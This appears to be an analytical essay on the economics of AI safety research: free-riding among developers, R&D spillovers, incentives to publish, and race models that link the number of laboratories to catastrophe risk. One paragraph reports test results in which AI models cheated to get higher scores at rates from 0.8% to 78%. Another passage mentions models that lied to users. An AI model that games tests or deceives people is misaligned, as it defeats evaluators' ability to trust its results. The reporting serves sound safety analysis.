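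Some people also want to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave 10 dollars to all but one member of a group. Any of the others could give up 1 or 4 dollars to get the unlucky one most of the bonus too, and only the first volunteer had to pay. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible moment, and the share was highest when helping was cheap and the experimenters announced who had paid. If 15% of laboratories were this eager to help, the chance of at least one such laboratory would be 39% among three and 86% among twelve. Companies are not people in an experiment, but a laboratory that wants credit for solving a safety problem may behave in the same way.

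Developers can also see that nobody has acted and change their minds, which the game does not allow, so waiting for a volunteer is more likely to delay a project than to prevent it. The delay still matters if models become more dangerous in the meantime.

### When several attempts are better than one

In Diekmann's game, a project succeeds whenever at least one player takes it on, but safety research often fails. If each developer's attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 20%, this chance is 20% with one developer, 49% with three and 89% with ten.

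These figures assume that every developer tries, even if its attempt is probably unnecessary. Suppose an attempt costs a twentieth of the benefit. If six other developers are trying, there is a 26% chance that all of them fail. A seventh attempt therefore raises the chance of success by about 5.2 percentage points, slightly more than the 5 points needed to cover its cost. An eighth attempt adds only 4.2 points, so if there are eight or more developers, some will hold back. The table compares this case with a project that is certain to succeed and costs a quarter of the benefit.

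| Number of developers | Certain project: nobody funds it | Uncertain project: nobody succeeds if all try | Uncertain project: nobody succeeds if developers free-ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 6 | 19% | 26% | 26% |
| 10 | 21% | 11% | 21% |
| 12 | 22% | 7% | 22% |

Adding developers helps when attempts often fail and are cheap enough for everyone to try. Once some developers start to hold back, free-riding cancels the gain from further attempts. If the first attempt is sure to work, adding developers only gives each of them a reason to wait for someone else to make it.

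The attempts may also be less independent than the formula assumes. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods against sycophancy had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers. Anthropic found that agents without different starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. These agents were copies of one AI model, so laboratories should differ more, but laboratories read the same papers and increasingly use such agents. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the approach everyone favours cannot work, and that otherwise each attempt succeeds 40% of the time. One developer then has a 20% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only about 50%, instead of the 89% it would be if their attempts were independent.

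### Checking the answer

It may not be clear whether any developer has solved the problem. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, worry that research done largely by AI agents could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then wrongly believe that its next system was safe. If every developer had adopted the same solution, they would all share the mistake.

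Testing is therefore closer to total effort than to best effort, because a second audit can find what the first one missed. If each independent check had a 30% chance of exposing a particular flaw, three checks would expose it 66% of the time and ten checks 97%. Additional contributors also help with repeating experiments on different models and reporting incidents. Developers have some reason to do this work themselves, since they need to know whether a borrowed method works on their own systems. They have less reason to publish what they find, although Google DeepMind published its findings on probes.

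### When everyone has to apply the method

If an accident at any one developer could harm everyone, applying a known method is a weakest-effort problem. Suppose each developer independently has a 95% chance of applying it properly. The chance that all N do is 0.95^N, which is 86% for three developers, 60% for ten and 54% for twelve. For ten developers to do as well as three, each would need to be about 98.5% reliable.

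The campaign to eradicate smallpox came close to failing even though the incentives were good. Barrett's chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods cites estimates that eradication cost about 100 million dollars more than continued control and saved the world about 1.35 billion dollars a year. Countries could also stop vaccinating once smallpox was gone. AI developers lack that advantage, because they have to keep monitoring their models and test every new one.

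Current models differ widely in behaviour that every developer has reason to prevent. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the security company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a better score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports similar differences on a test by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. These tests measure only how models behave, so they don't show whether a developer ignored a known remedy or tried one that failed. Even the lowest rates are a concern. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero because agents have many opportunities to cheat every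 day. At 0.8% per opportunity, an agent with 100 opportunities has a 55% chance of cheating at least once.

The weakest-effort rule is too strict for developers whose models could not do widespread harm. If only four of twelve companies with safety frameworks had systems that dangerous, only those four could cause a catastrophe. That number would grow as the others caught up.

Having more developers can raise the chance that someone finds a method but lower the chance that all of them apply it. The free-riding column of the table gives the chance that nobody finds the method, so subtracting it from 100% and multiplying by the chance of full application gives the chance that someone finds the method and every developer then applies it. That chance is 42% with three developers, 54% with six and 42% again with twelve. The best number of developers depends on the assumed probabilities. For open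 research problems, such as supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, a larger group is more likely to include someone who succeeds. For tasks with known methods, such as monitoring deployed models, protecting their weights from theft and holding back a model that fails its tests, each additional developer with dangerous systems is one more that could fail.

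## Why would a developer publish research that helps its rivals?

The models so far assume that a developer that funds a project bears its cost but is not harmed when others gain. In practice, the main AI developers sell similar products to the same customers, so a finding that makes a rival's model cheaper or more reliable can take sales from the developer that paid for it. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for manufacturers.

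### What a spillover costs the firm that did the research

*Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (Spence, 1984) describes how spillovers weaken each firm's reason to do research, because rivals get part of the benefit. But spillovers also let an industry cut costs by a given amount with less research, because firms don't have to repeat each other's work.

*Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) introduced the model that most later work starts from. Two firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. Each firm first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. One unit of research lowers the firm's own cost per product by 1 and its rival's by β (beta). This spillover ranges from 0 if nothing leaks to 1 if everything does. Each further unit of research costs more than the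 last.

When a firm's own cost falls by 1, it raises its output by 2 units, where the size of a unit depends on the market. When its rival's cost falls by 1, the rival expands, the price drops and the firm cuts its own output by 1 unit. A unit of research lowers the firm's cost by 1 and, through leakage, its rival's cost by β. It therefore raises the firm's output by 2 − β and changes the rival's by 2β − 1. A firm's profit on sales rises with the square of its output, so the more its research leaks, the less the firm earns from it.

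Safety research fits this model when it makes a product more reliable, because a model that fails less often costs less to offer. Suppose the price is 460 minus total output, each firm starts with a cost of 250 per product, and x units of research cost 2x². A firm that does 20 units of research pays 800. Before subtracting that 800, it gains 2,044 by keeping the results secret and 978 by publishing them. Publishing costs it 1,067, more than the research did. The rival is 1,867 better off than under secrecy, so it could afford to pay for publication, but it has no reason to pay once the results are out.

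### Deciding alone and deciding together

Now suppose that both firms do research. A firm that sets its budget alone ignores what its research does to the other's profit. Firms that set their research budgets together, while still competing for customers, take that effect into account. If β is below one half, each firm's research harms the other, so coordinating firms do less of it. If β is above one half, the research helps the other firm, and coordinating firms do more. In the example, each firm does the following amounts of research:

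| Spillover (β) | Each firm decides alone | Firms coordinate research | Best for firms and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 12 | 30 |
| 0.25 | 23 | 16 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 17 | 25 | 74 |
| 1 | 13 | 30 | 105 |

With complete spillovers, coordinating research more than doubles the amount done, but the total is still less than a third of what would be best. If the two firms also coordinated their output, they would do slightly more research, 35 units each, but sell less and charge more.

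In an erratum to the same article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that firms find it harder to keep the benefits of generic research to themselves than those of applied development. Much safety research is generic, so its spillovers are probably above one half. The last two rows of the table show this case, in which firms that decide alone do less research than firms that coordinate. A developer can also raise β by publishing, but in this model it never wants to, so any reason to publish has to come from outside the model.

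### What changes with more firms

The threshold of one half stays the same when more firms enter this kind of market. The new firms also benefit from the research, and their gains offset each other so that one firm's research still changes each rival's output by 2β − 1. However, the number of firms does change how much a firm can earn from research it shares. In the table below, the two gains columns show what a single firm earns, before paying the 800, from 20 units of research that no other firm has done. The last two columns show total research when all firms do some and spillovers are complete.

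| Number of firms | Gain if kept secret | Gain if published | Total research, deciding alone | Total research, coordinating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,044 | 978 | 26 | 60 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 550 | 22 | 82 |
| 6 | 1,322 | 180 | 14 | 122 |
| 12 | 937 | 52 | 8 | 156 |

Secret research covers its cost of 800 even with twelve firms, but published research covers it only with two. When all firms do research and everything leaks, total research falls by about 70% as the number of firms grows from two to twelve, while the amount they would choose together rises. This resembles the earlier case in which developers split a fixed stake, because each newcomer takes part of the market.

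Suzumura (1992), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers*, extended the analysis to any number of firms. When spillovers are large enough, firms do too little research whether or not they coordinate it, even compared with what a planner would choose if it could set research budgets but not output.

*Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) showed that if firms agree to pool everything they find but each still sets its own research budget, costs fall less and customers pay more than if the firms had no agreement. In the two-firm example, raising β from 0.5 to 1 cuts each firm's research from 20 to 13, and its total cost reduction, including what it gets from the other firm's research, falls from 30 to 26. If AI developers agreed to publish all their safety findings but not on how much to spend, they might end up with less of the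 safety research that improves products.

### Evidence from corporate science

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research*, tested whether companies do less science when rivals use it. They collected 800,000 scientific papers that American companies published between 1980 and 2015 and searched patent references for them. They treated a citation in a company's own patents as a sign that it was using its research, and a citation in a competitor's patents as a sign that a rival was. Companies published more when they used their own research and less when rivals used it.

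In a working-paper version, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020) estimated how citations to a company's research relate to how much it publishes. Their sample covered 3,807 listed manufacturers, and those that published averaged 19 papers a year. Each additional citation from a rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and each additional citation from the company's own patents with about 0.33 more. A promising field attracts both the company and its rivals, which could hide the effect, so the researchers used changes in tax credits that made rivals patent more or less for unrelated reasons. They still did not claim to have proved causation.

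They also found that research useful to the company that produces it tends to be useful to others. Papers that a company's own patents cited received 1.1 citations from other companies on average, compared with 0.1 for papers they did not cite. They give the example of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, whose discoveries helped Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. Xerox still recovered its investment, at least for a time, because some of the research, such as the laser printer, was close to its main business. Petri, which Anthropic built for its own audits, is a similar case.

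Companies increasingly use their rivals' research. According to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021), a company's patents in 1990 cited rivals' science about as often as its own, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals' science. Arora and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why research has become a smaller part of corporate R&D.

Spillovers can hurt the company that creates them and still greatly benefit everyone else. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured how much one company's research adds to the knowledge of companies working on similar technology and how much business it takes from companies selling in the same markets. They used changes in federal and state tax incentives to isolate the effect of research spending in a panel of American firms. The gains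 were much larger than the losses, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the company. With data up to 2015, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018) found in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* that the return to society from an additional dollar of research had risen from about three times the company's return to about four times.

A ratio of 4 means that a company counting only its own return ignores three quarters of the benefit. The figure is an average across industries, though. AI developers are unusually close in both technology and markets, so they can learn more from a rival's paper and lose more business by publishing their own. Bloom and colleagues also found that smaller firms' research benefits society less, because those firms work in technological niches. If the same holds in AI, a general method from a leading developer will help more laboratories than a specialist's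 method.

Historical evidence gives some support to the model's prediction about the number of developers. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, by Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, examines American companies in the 1920s and 1930s. Companies near the scientific frontier were likely to invest in research, especially if they were large and had few competitors, and so could keep more of the benefit.

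### Selling safety to customers

A developer can recover some of the cost of safety research by selling a safer model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers one provider whose language model serves competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer their customers. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training, which helps all the companies. Each company then bargains with the provider over a fee and decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes, which helps no other company.

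The agencies free-ride on the provider. In the model, each agency wants a certain amount of protection and buys only what the provider has not already supplied. Suppose ten agencies each want 30 units of protection, and n units of the provider's safety data protect each agency as much as √n units of its own, because general data fits its tasks less well. If the provider supplies 25 units, each agency gets the equivalent of 5 and buys 25 of its own instead of 30. The provider's 25 units therefore save the ten agencies 50 units in total.

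If all units cost the same, 25 units also maximises the industry's joint profit. But the provider gets only part of the saving through its fees, and if it can claim half, it stops at 6.25 units. With twenty agencies, joint profit is highest at 100 units and the provider stops at 25. So the provider spends more when it has more customers, but still provides only a quarter of the amount that would maximise joint profit. Tsoy points out that the agencies would pay for the additional work as a group, but each negotiates its fee separately.

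In this example, the provider's low spending makes safety more expensive but does not reduce it, because the agencies make up the difference and each ends up with 30 units. Protection rises when the provider supplies more than the agencies would have bought for themselves, which becomes more likely as the number of agencies grows. Tsoy also finds that competition generally drives the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise industry profit, because each wants to win business from the others.

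Customers can pay for safety that improves the product they buy. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic replies or unqualified legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It also has only one provider, so it does not address whether a provider would share its methods with a competitor.

### Fear of a rival's accident

Besides any direct harm, a serious accident at one AI company could make customers distrust the whole industry and lead governments to restrict it. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in sales by publishing a safety method, and $2 billion if its only rival had an accident. Publishing then pays if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than half a percentage point. With eleven such rivals, lowering each one's chance by about 0.05 percentage points would be enough.

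As the number of firms grows, the commercial loss from publishing first rises and then falls. In the example with 20 units of research, the loss, measured as the gain from secrecy minus the gain from publication, is 1,067 with two firms, 1,250 with three, 1,143 with six and 885 with twelve. More competitors could therefore make a developer more willing to release a method it already has, even as they make it less willing to pay for a new one. This holds only if the rivals would use the method. A developer might also expect a small accident elsewhere to send customers its way, which would give it less reason to help prevent one.

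### Learning, hiring and setting the terms

Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that a firm's research produces new findings and also builds "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise, understand and use what others have found. Google DeepMind, for example, needed its own specialists to find out why Anthropic's probe design raised so many false alarms on Gemini and to fix the design.

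Absorptive capacity, the ability to use others' research, can weaken free-riding. In the two-developer example at the start, a project costs 6 and is worth 4 to each developer, so each does better by waiting for the other. Suppose, however, that a developer with no project of its own can use only a quarter of the other's results. If B funds its project, A now gets 1 by waiting and 2 by funding its own, so A funds it. If B does nothing, A still loses 2 by going alone. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both fund projects and one where neither does, and each developer will fund its project if it is confident enough that the other will too.

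One reason to publish research is to attract researchers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) observes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations, and that this probably matters most to the most capable young researchers. This motive should be stronger when several developers compete for the same people than when there is only one employer. Bostrom adds that publishing brings a company prestige and lets its managers compare in-house work with outside standards. Since copying an idea takes time, its originator also keeps a head start after sharing it. Doing research can help a developer learn from others, but that is a reason to do the research rather than to publish it.

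A developer whose tests are widely used also influences what other developers measure. When xAI adapted Petri for its own audit, it started with scenarios and scores that reflected Anthropic's view of what counts as misbehaviour. Regulators who need a test are also likely to build on an existing one.

Findings by Arora and colleagues suggest that reputation may be a limited motive for publishing. If companies published mainly to impress customers, regulators or recruits, citations from rivals should raise a company's market value, because they confirm that its science is good. In their data, citations from rivals lowered it. However, they studied manufacturers, and talented researchers may be worth more to an AI laboratory than to most of those companies.

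### Publishing to look responsible

Rivalry can itself be a reason to publish. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. It argues that competing developers have an incentive to scrutinise each other's systems and publish technical safety work, to look more responsible than their rivals. A single project would lack this incentive. The essay, which Forethought calls a rough note, leaves open whether such "races to the top" would outweigh races to the bottom.

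One critic who replied to the note had seen no race to the top. The critic said that companies had mostly published work with no direct use in products, and that sharing a real solution would mean giving valuable intellectual property to competitors. The critic also doubted that customers would reward the safer company, because environmental and social labels have only a small effect on what people buy, and perhaps fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one family of models is safe and another is not. A defender of the note replied that customers benefit from a model that will not act against them, and that those who cannot check a safety argument can rely on a government institute that can.

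The critic later pointed out that people had kept using capable models that lied to them, and the defender agreed that this weakened the case. The defender still thought two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

Companies now publish more applied work, such as Google DeepMind's study of probes, than the critic described. But a developer still gains more reputation from findings that outsiders notice, such as a striking new test, than from carefully repeating somebody else's experiment or reporting its own failure. One competitor is also enough to give a developer somebody to outdo, so a twelfth developer adds little to this motive and may prefer to compete on price.

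### When a safety finding also makes models more capable

Some safety findings stay private because they would improve rivals' models in ways besides safety. Training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make AI systems do what people intend, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Anthropic's agents looked for a method that would let a weaker model train a stronger one, which would help any developer build better products if it worked on frontier models.

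In the spillover model, publishing hurts a developer only to the extent that the finding makes its rivals' products cheaper or better. A developer loses little by releasing a test for sabotage, which does little for a rival's sales, but loses a good deal more by releasing a training method that makes a model both more honest and more accurate. Developers should therefore be more willing to share tests and warnings than training methods, even when the methods would do more for safety.

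Fear of speeding up a race can also justify secrecy. In an earlier version of his paper, Bostrom (2016) argued that shared algorithms and code would bring competitors closer together near the end of a race to build superintelligent AI. A leading developer that needed another six months to build controls for a finished system might then lose its lead by waiting. It might also have to reject a safety measure that made its system run a hundred times slower. He expected safety work to be fairly open anyway, so more openness across the whole field would speed up other AI work more than safety work.

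Bostrom considers it clearly good for developers to be open about safety techniques, provided that this does not make them much more open about their other work. He thinks developers are more likely to be mistaken about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on what it can do, so outside reviewers should improve safety work more than other work. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety because it is a public good, while a developer's own staff have stronger private reasons to improve performance.

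Bostrom's condition is easy to meet for a test or an incident report, but hard to meet for a training method that improves capabilities as well as safety. Whether it is met also depends on how close the competitors are. If a developer's only rival is years behind, publishing a method that improves the rival's capabilities does little to reduce the developer's lead. If several rivals are a few months behind, the same paper could take away the time the developer had meant to spend on safety.

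## Do more competitors move effort from safety to speed?

Testing a finished model for another month, or moving computing power from training to safety work, delays its release. The developer alone is set back by the delay, but it shares the benefit with everyone a disaster would have harmed. This gives developers a second reason, besides free-riding, to do too little about safety.

Suppose three developers each own a business worth $10 billion, and a disaster at any one of them would destroy all three businesses. If a developer tests its model for an extra month, the chance of a disaster falls by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million to each of the three. A developer that tests alone loses $50 million because its revenue arrives later and $150 million because customers move to its rivals, so it ends up $100 million worse off. If all three test, no customers move, and each gains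 $300 million from the lower risk at a cost of $50 million.

Two forces keep the developers from testing. One is the *hazard externality*, in which a developer that takes a risk endangers all three businesses but counts only the danger to its own. The other is competition for customers, which raises the cost of a delay from $50 million to $200 million. In this example, neither force alone would be enough. With no customers to lose, a developer would gain $100 million from testing and pay $50 million. If it still competed for customers but cared equally about all three businesses, it would gain $300 million and pay $200 million.

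### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while investing in safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when more firms divide the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

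A simpler model shows why. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its system is safe equals the share of its own resources that it spends on safety. A firm that moves resources to speed takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, and it can take more when its rivals together hold a larger share of that chance. Two firms then each put 33% of their resources into speed, three put in 40%, six 45% and twelve 48%. In this model, going from two firms to three adds almost as much danger as going from three to twelve.

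Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it safely, and every firm loses 200 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the expected value of winning is 90 − 20 = 70. If many firms compete and the risk is 40%, it is 60 − 80 = −20, and every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out expects to lose 80 if a rival wins at the same risk, so it stays in. In this example, the critical size is the number of firms at which the risk passes one third.

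In an interview with the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda said that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate". Bueno de Mesquita added that this may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions, since common rules would relieve them of the pressure to keep pace. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about the United States and China. In its model, both countries undervalue waiting because each fears coming second.

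When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, the risk can fall because developers can put some of the extra money or computing power into safety, but above the critical size the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two or three firms more dangerous.

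### A scenario with three laboratories

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the two forces in a model of the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge grows every month and reduces the danger at every later stage, so going slower is usually safer. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. If none happens, the laboratories compete for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's value, and each month of head start improves a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8%.

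| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95%, the maximum | 15 months | 81% |
| Three laboratories, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories, best common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

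The common rule is the single research share that would maximise the laboratories' joint payoff. Under it, they accept another month of delay if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger, by at least 0.25%. This threshold is the monthly discount rate, the cost of receiving future earnings a month later. With three laboratories, a racing laboratory requires a reduction of at least 8.3%. Its threshold is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the discount rate, κ (kappa) is the value of a month's lead in the contest, and π (pi) is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term is 0.75%, three times the discount rate, because each laboratory bears the full cost of its own delay but counts only a third of the harm it prevents. The second term, from the contest, adds 7.5 percentage points.

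Gan's inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories use half their computing power for research and chose κ to produce that result. The model therefore shows how far a common rule would depart from an 18-month race, but does not predict such a race. The 69 months also depend on how fast safety knowledge builds up. Gan assumed that it grows by the same amount every month, however little the laboratories spend on capability research, so waiting always adds to it.

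The relative importance of the two forces is less certain. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39% if it is removed second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest's share of it, averaged over the two orders, falls from 65% to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, the discount rate and the hazard externality alone would push laboratories past the assumed speed.

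### What each additional laboratory adds

In the table, adding laboratories does not change the total danger at a given research share, so each of four laboratories accounts for a quarter of it. Each new laboratory makes the others race harder, because every laboratory considers a smaller part of the harm and has one more rival to take the prize from.

Gan also considers laboratories that each add their own danger, which seems closer to what happens when a new company trains its own frontier models. The hazard externality then stays the same size as laboratories join. The contest weakens beyond three laboratories, because each has a smaller chance of winning and still has its existing business to lose. Laboratories may then slow down as more join, but total risk rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one laboratory to five. Extending the formula to twelve laboratories implies that each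 would spend about 11% of its computing power on research, compared with 50% when there are three. But there would be four times as many sources of danger, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 95%.

One laboratory's restraint achieves little. If one of three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement the rule would bring if it bound all three. For the same reason, the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, does not slow the race in this model.

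Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slower. Gan finds that this depends on the number of laboratories. If one of N evenly matched laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times what a laboratory keeps without it. That multiple is 0 for two laboratories, 3 for three, 24 for six and 120 for twelve. In Gan's scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times as much, so a slight slowdown by one laboratory would make its rival slow down if there were two laboratories, but would make the others speed up if there were six.

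### Publishing every capability finding

The most surprising result from Gan's model is that laboratories slow to the pace of the common rule if every laboratory publishes all its capability findings immediately. They then all work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each laboratory's research also advances everyone's systems, so the laboratory has to weigh all the danger that its research adds.

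Gan's result seems to contradict Bostrom's worry that openness brings competitors closer together and leaves the leader no time for safety. But Bostrom considered partial openness, while Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication. Gan notes that delays would restore part of the head start, that secret research would give laboratories a reason to speed up again, and that foreign rivals could read the findings too. Outside the model, free-riding might also slow the race, because complete openness would make capability research a public good and tempt developers to leave the expensive parts of it to each other.

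A leader could also share only some of its discoveries. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leading state that does this if its rival stops pursuing the most dangerous technology. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers help with civilian nuclear power to states that give up nuclear weapons. A single payment would not work, because the rival could take the money and go on racing. Continued sharing keeps the rival close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both sides have a reason to keep the bargain. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too large nor too small.

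### When two firms slow down by themselves

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention. In their model, a safety line represents the progress of safety research and institutions, and it rises at a constant rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when at least one firm's capabilities are above the line. Each firm can race, pause or keep pace with the line, and can change its speed at any time.

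Suppose a racing firm gains one unit of capability a year while the line rises by half a unit. Each unit raises the firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms race instead of keeping to the line, each firm's profits grow about 5 percentage points a year faster. If the danger above the line is less than 5% a year, this gain outweighs it, and restraint cannot last. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up about 10 percentage points of growth a year. If the danger is more than 10% a year, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never does, so all-out racing cannot last. Between 5% and 10%, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

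Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If the line rises by 0.8 units a year, the two thresholds fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%. A danger of 8% a year, which had allowed either outcome, now rules out all-out racing. This does not guarantee restraint from every starting point, because a leader already far above the line may prefer to keep going.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms can hide new models until release, one can build a lead before the other notices, and in the intermediate range restraint lasts only if that delay is short. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by reporting progress earlier. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) find that openness about capabilities has mixed effects. Two rivals in their model compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners on safety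 if they learn they are close. Openness makes things worse mainly when a tiny lead decides the winner, as in an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman.

Free-riding cannot arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because safety progress raises the line at the same rate whatever the firms do. If the firms had to raise it through their own research, each would be tempted to do less because the other's research would raise it too. In the example, if free-riding slowed the line's rise from 0.8 to 0.5 units a year, a danger of 8% would no longer be enough to rule out racing. Too little shared research can therefore cause a race as well as make one less safe.

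### Does shared safety research make rivals safer or just faster?

Drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster, which cancels part of the safety benefit. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* applies this idea, known as risk compensation, to a model by Trager, Bova and colleagues. In one scenario, researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and share it with every company, but a few years later the systems are as risky as before. Each company has used the method to release a more capable system at the same level of risk, because its rivals were doing so too.

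The method is sure to help only if companies are already building the most capable systems they can, because they then can't respond to it by increasing performance. Modeling Cooperation therefore reaches the counterintuitive conclusion that safety improvements are most reliable when companies care little about safety. Companies that are already holding back may respond to a small improvement by holding back less.

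*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that the total danger can even rise. In its model, two states, one ahead of the other, gain knowledge at random and decide in each period whether to deploy a technology. Each can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both states. In one example, enmity is 0.3, meaning that each state finds its rival's victory 30% as bad as a disaster. The figures below use the example's other values and give the chance that the race ends in disaster under the safest behaviour that is stable at each level of risk.

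| Risk each time a state deploys its most capable version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Wait, and deploy a weaker version if they draw level | 3.7% |
| 18% | Leader deploys a weaker version; both deploy the most capable if they draw level | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both deploy their most capable version at once | 17% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |
| 6% | The same | 6.4% |

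Suppose a shared safety finding cuts the risk of the most capable version from 22% to 16%. Each deployment is now safer, but the states stop holding back, and the chance of disaster rises from 3.7% to 17%. Even a cut to 6% would leave them worse off than before the finding. The danger rises when the states were holding back and the improvement is just large enough to make them stop. After that, each further improvement reduces the danger. With higher enmity, states deploy their most capable versions even at higher risk, so safety findings start to help sooner.

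Modeling Cooperation considers such a net increase highly unlikely in practice, because in the model by Trager and colleagues it depends on restrictive assumptions. It arises more easily in the model by Stafford and colleagues, where states choose between a few separate versions, so a small improvement can cause a large change in behaviour. Real decisions fall somewhere between gradual adjustments and a choice among a few options. A developer can adjust its use of computing power by small amounts, but whether to release a model it has held back is closer to a yes-or-no decision. If a rival published a monitoring method good enough to settle the developer's doubts, the developer might release a model it would otherwise have kept internal.

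In Gan's model, where laboratories adjust their speed gradually, speeding up cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed. Laboratories instead raise their research from 50% to 61% of computing power, and the chance falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, speeding up cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. With four or five laboratories, all of them already race at maximum speed in this scenario, so they would cancel none of it. Shared research therefore reduces risk most reliably in a crowded race, which is also the most dangerous kind. Real developers may have no such limit, since they could also respond to added safety by releasing AI more widely or giving AI agents more freedom.

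### Cheaper computing power

Governments and companies could also improve safety by making computing power cheaper. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examine when this would work. In their model, developers divide computing power between performance and safety, and a more capable system can be harder to make safe. Suppose that four times as much computing power doubles performance and, at a given level of performance, also doubles the odds of avoiding a disaster. If a 1% gain in performance lowers those odds by more than 1%, a developer that increases computing power for both by the same proportion ends up with a more dangerous system.

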